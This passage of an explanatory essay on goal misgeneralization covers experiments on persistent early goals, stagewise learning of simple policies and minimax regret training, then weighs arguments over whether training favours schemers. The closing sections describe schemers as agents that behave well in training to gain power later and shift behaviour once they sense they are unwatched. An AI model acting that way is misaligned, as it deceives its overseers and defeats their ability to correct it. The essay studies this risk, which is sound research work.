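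When the same agent is then trained on a red ring, the ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so it needs only 4 more, of which "ring" gets 3.2 and "red" 0.8. A red cross is now worth 5.8 and a red ring 5, so the agent would still choose its old goal over its new one 69% of the time. Brown and Young likewise observed in their agents that values from the first stage persisted through the second and that existing values held back the growth of new ones. The order of the two stages could change an agent's final values, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. Each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same type of network in the same kind of maze.

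### Simple policies come first

If early goals tend to persist, it matters which goals come early. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) predict that agents move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They prove a result for an idealised Bayesian learner, which after n runs favours the policy with the lowest value of

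n · G + λ · log n

where G is the regret and λ is the local learning coefficient. λ measures complexity by how precisely the network's parameters must be set. If a large region of nearby settings performs almost as well, λ is low. The formula works much like a two-part code, with regret in place of misfit. A more complex policy with lower regret takes over once

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

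Their test environment was an open grid in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in about 40% of levels and in a random cell in the others. The agents went through three stages, and Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in 25 runs:

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
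| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The last two stages differ in λ by 203. If the corner policy lost 0.05 of return per run, the idealised learner would switch to the cheese after about 43,000 runs. If the cheese were outside the corner less often and the loss were only 0.005, the switch would take about 540,000 runs. A designer who stopped training before the switch would have an agent that heads for the corner.

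This is the clearest evidence that agents learn simple behaviour first, and it includes a measurement of complexity. But λ measures the complexity of the policy's parameters, not of its goal. It gradually fell during the third stage while the behaviour hardly changed, so the same goal can correspond to several values of λ. The stages were also not inevitable, since agents skipped the corner stage when the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was placed randomly in at least 60% of levels. The theorem does not cover gradient descent, which the researchers link to it only by analogy.

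In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Simplicity does not readily explain this behaviour, because "collect keys, and visit chests now and then" is hardly a simpler goal than "open chests". The most likely explanation is that the agent succeeded at collecting keys more often. An untrained agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, because opening a chest requires finding both a key and a chest. This explanation remains a guess, since no experiment varied the frequency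 of success while holding everything else fixed.

### Training on the levels where goals differ

In CoinRun and the shield world, the remedy was more varied training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how much variety is enough and how to get more from rare cases. They call each particular layout a level and sort levels by comparing the intended goal with a given proxy:

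- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than C of the intended return.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a small share α of levels are C-distinguishing during training, and a larger share β are C-distinguishing during deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

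Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average return over the training levels, but in practice stops within some margin ε of the best possible average. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy, which can lose more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the learner's biases.

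Minimax regret training optimises for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. Because the agent can observe which level it is in, one policy could be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it encounters later. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

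The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise return. If it minimised return, it could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the agent would learn nothing about cheese. Regret there is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret would not choose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, using ordinary training on randomly drawn levels as the baseline. These are the shares of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training began to produce the intended goal, with CoinRun for comparison:

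| Environment | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | End of the level | 2% (smallest share tested above zero) |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | The corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Extra keys | About 10% |

The success with 2% in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

One regret-based method, robust prioritised level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Agents trained with ACCEL using the exact regret did so in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

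Computing exact regret requires a program that solves each level, which rarely exists for real tasks. A practical estimate is the agent's best return so far in a level minus its current average return there. This worked badly in keys and chests because the agent rarely happened to get a high return in levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there was small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When the training levels included no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

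### How this compares with a simplicity penalty

A simplicity penalty favours simpler goals among those that fit the training situations, while minimax regret changes the situations so that fewer goals fit. If "go to the corner" is simpler for the network than "go to the cheese", a penalty strengthens the wrong goal. As in the 20-bit proxy example, correcting the error then takes more situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Regret-based training supplies more of these situations and works whichever goal is simpler.

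Minimax regret has two requirements that a penalty does not. The designer must be able to put the agent in situations that distinguish between the possible goals before deployment, and the reward must be right in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both. The second assumption is a serious restriction when the reward is learned. Suppose a reward model gives too high a reward when the spoon is behind the patient's head. An agent that sensibly stops at the mouth would then have high regret under that model, so the adversary would select those situations and train the agent to exploit the error. Minimax regret brings the agent's goal closer to the reward function it receives, so a faulty reward function would make the agent more dangerous.

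### The argument that training favours schemers

Varied training also fails against a schemer, an agent that has a long-term goal and understands that it is in training. It behaves well and earns high reward in every training situation so that it can gain power and pursue its goal later. Because its regret in training is close to zero, an adversary that searches for high-regret situations will not expose it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the case for expecting schemers.

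Carlsmith thinks scheming deserves to be taken seriously because so many goals could lead to it. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to perform well in training, whereas an agent that performs well without scheming needs one of a few specific goals. He doesn't conclude that training will probably produce a schemer, because training may favour non-schemers for other reasons.

The simplicity argument adds that training can choose from all those long-term goals and will tend to settle on a short one. A specification such as "act in accordance with human values" could be much longer. Carlsmith discusses a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger that divides an agent as follows:

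length of agent = length of world model + length of planning procedure + length of goal

If the first two parts are the same for every candidate, the shortest agent is the one with the shortest goal.

### How many bits a simple goal saves

Carlsmith mainly objects that the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the total. But a schemer can't save even these, because it must understand honesty to imitate it. All the candidates already have the concept in their world model and differ only in which concept their goal points to.

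A 50-bit pointer can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer therefore saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether a 50-bit advantage is small depends on how training selects for simplicity. In the mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing, a shorter algorithm frees parameters for other useful work. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion would make no noticeable difference to reward. If training instead resembles a draw from a simplicity prior, model size is irrelevant, and a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer's goal 2⁵⁰ times as probable. No training data would offset this, because both agents behave identically in training. Carlsmith mentions some support for the second mechanism from experiments by Mingard and others, in which randomly initialised networks were more likely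 to compute simple functions. But those networks were small, and a function from a few binary inputs to one output is very different from a goal.

### The length of the whole agent

The other weakness is the assumption that only goals differ in length. A schemer must also work out why reward serves its purposes and when it would be safe to stop behaving well. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning may need extra parameters. If it took more than 50 bits, it would outweigh the saving on the goal.

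An agent with a short specification doesn't need to have a short goal. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a commenter points out that "pick a goal at random when training starts" is a short specification, although the goal it produces can be anything. A preference for agents with short specifications would then be very little help in predicting their goals.

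Belrose and Pope object to treating the goal as a separate part of the agent. They argue that engineers get better results by training a network as a whole than by assembling reusable parts, so there is little reason to expect a separate part for the goal. In their view, an agent learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and observers describe the result as a goal. The CoinRun agent fits this description well, since its policy and critic learned different proxies. However, a small game-playing network is weak evidence about systems that make long-term plans.

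Belrose and Pope also parody the counting argument. Far more of the functions that fit a training set fail elsewhere than generalise, so counting should lead us to expect that networks never generalise. Yet in one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems did generalise. This is a strong reply to arguments in which every function counts equally, but a weaker one to arguments in which functions are weighted by simplicity, because addition has a much shorter description than nearly all the alternatives. Belrose and Pope extend the parody by suggesting that a network could be simpler still if it output a constant outside the training set, but such a network would have to encode which problems were in the training set, which takes many bits.

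### What the experiments say about schemers

Carlsmith points out that if training picked the shortest long-term goal regardless of the path it took, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that happened to be the shortest. He doubts this would happen. The agents in the experiments here pursued things that had been useful in training, such as the right-hand side of the screen, shields or keys, and Brown and Young found that earlier goals leave lasting traces. Both results suggest that the path matters. But none of these agents could scheme, so a goal of maximising hydrogen would have brought them no reward, and training would have removed it.

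The most encouraging result, from CoinRun, has the same problem. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that when a few per cent of coins were placed at random, agents could have learned many strange rules that fitted those levels. They learned to collect the coin, presumably because that was the simplest rule left. The reply is that a capable schemer would also collect every coin in training, whatever its goal, so even if the result rules out strange rules for playing CoinRun, an agent could still have a strange motive for playing it well.

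The formula of Elliott and colleagues does support part of the simplicity argument. If two policies have the same regret in training, the idealised learner favours the one with the lower λ, however long training lasts. But λ describes the whole policy, including any reasoning about when to behave, and nobody has measured it for a schemer and an honest agent with the same training record. Belrose and Pope expect the schemer to be more complex. They cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it is no longer being watched. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but an argument from general network biases can't support that much confidence. Carlsmith still thinks schemers probably have the simpler goals, by a margin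 that may be too small to matter.
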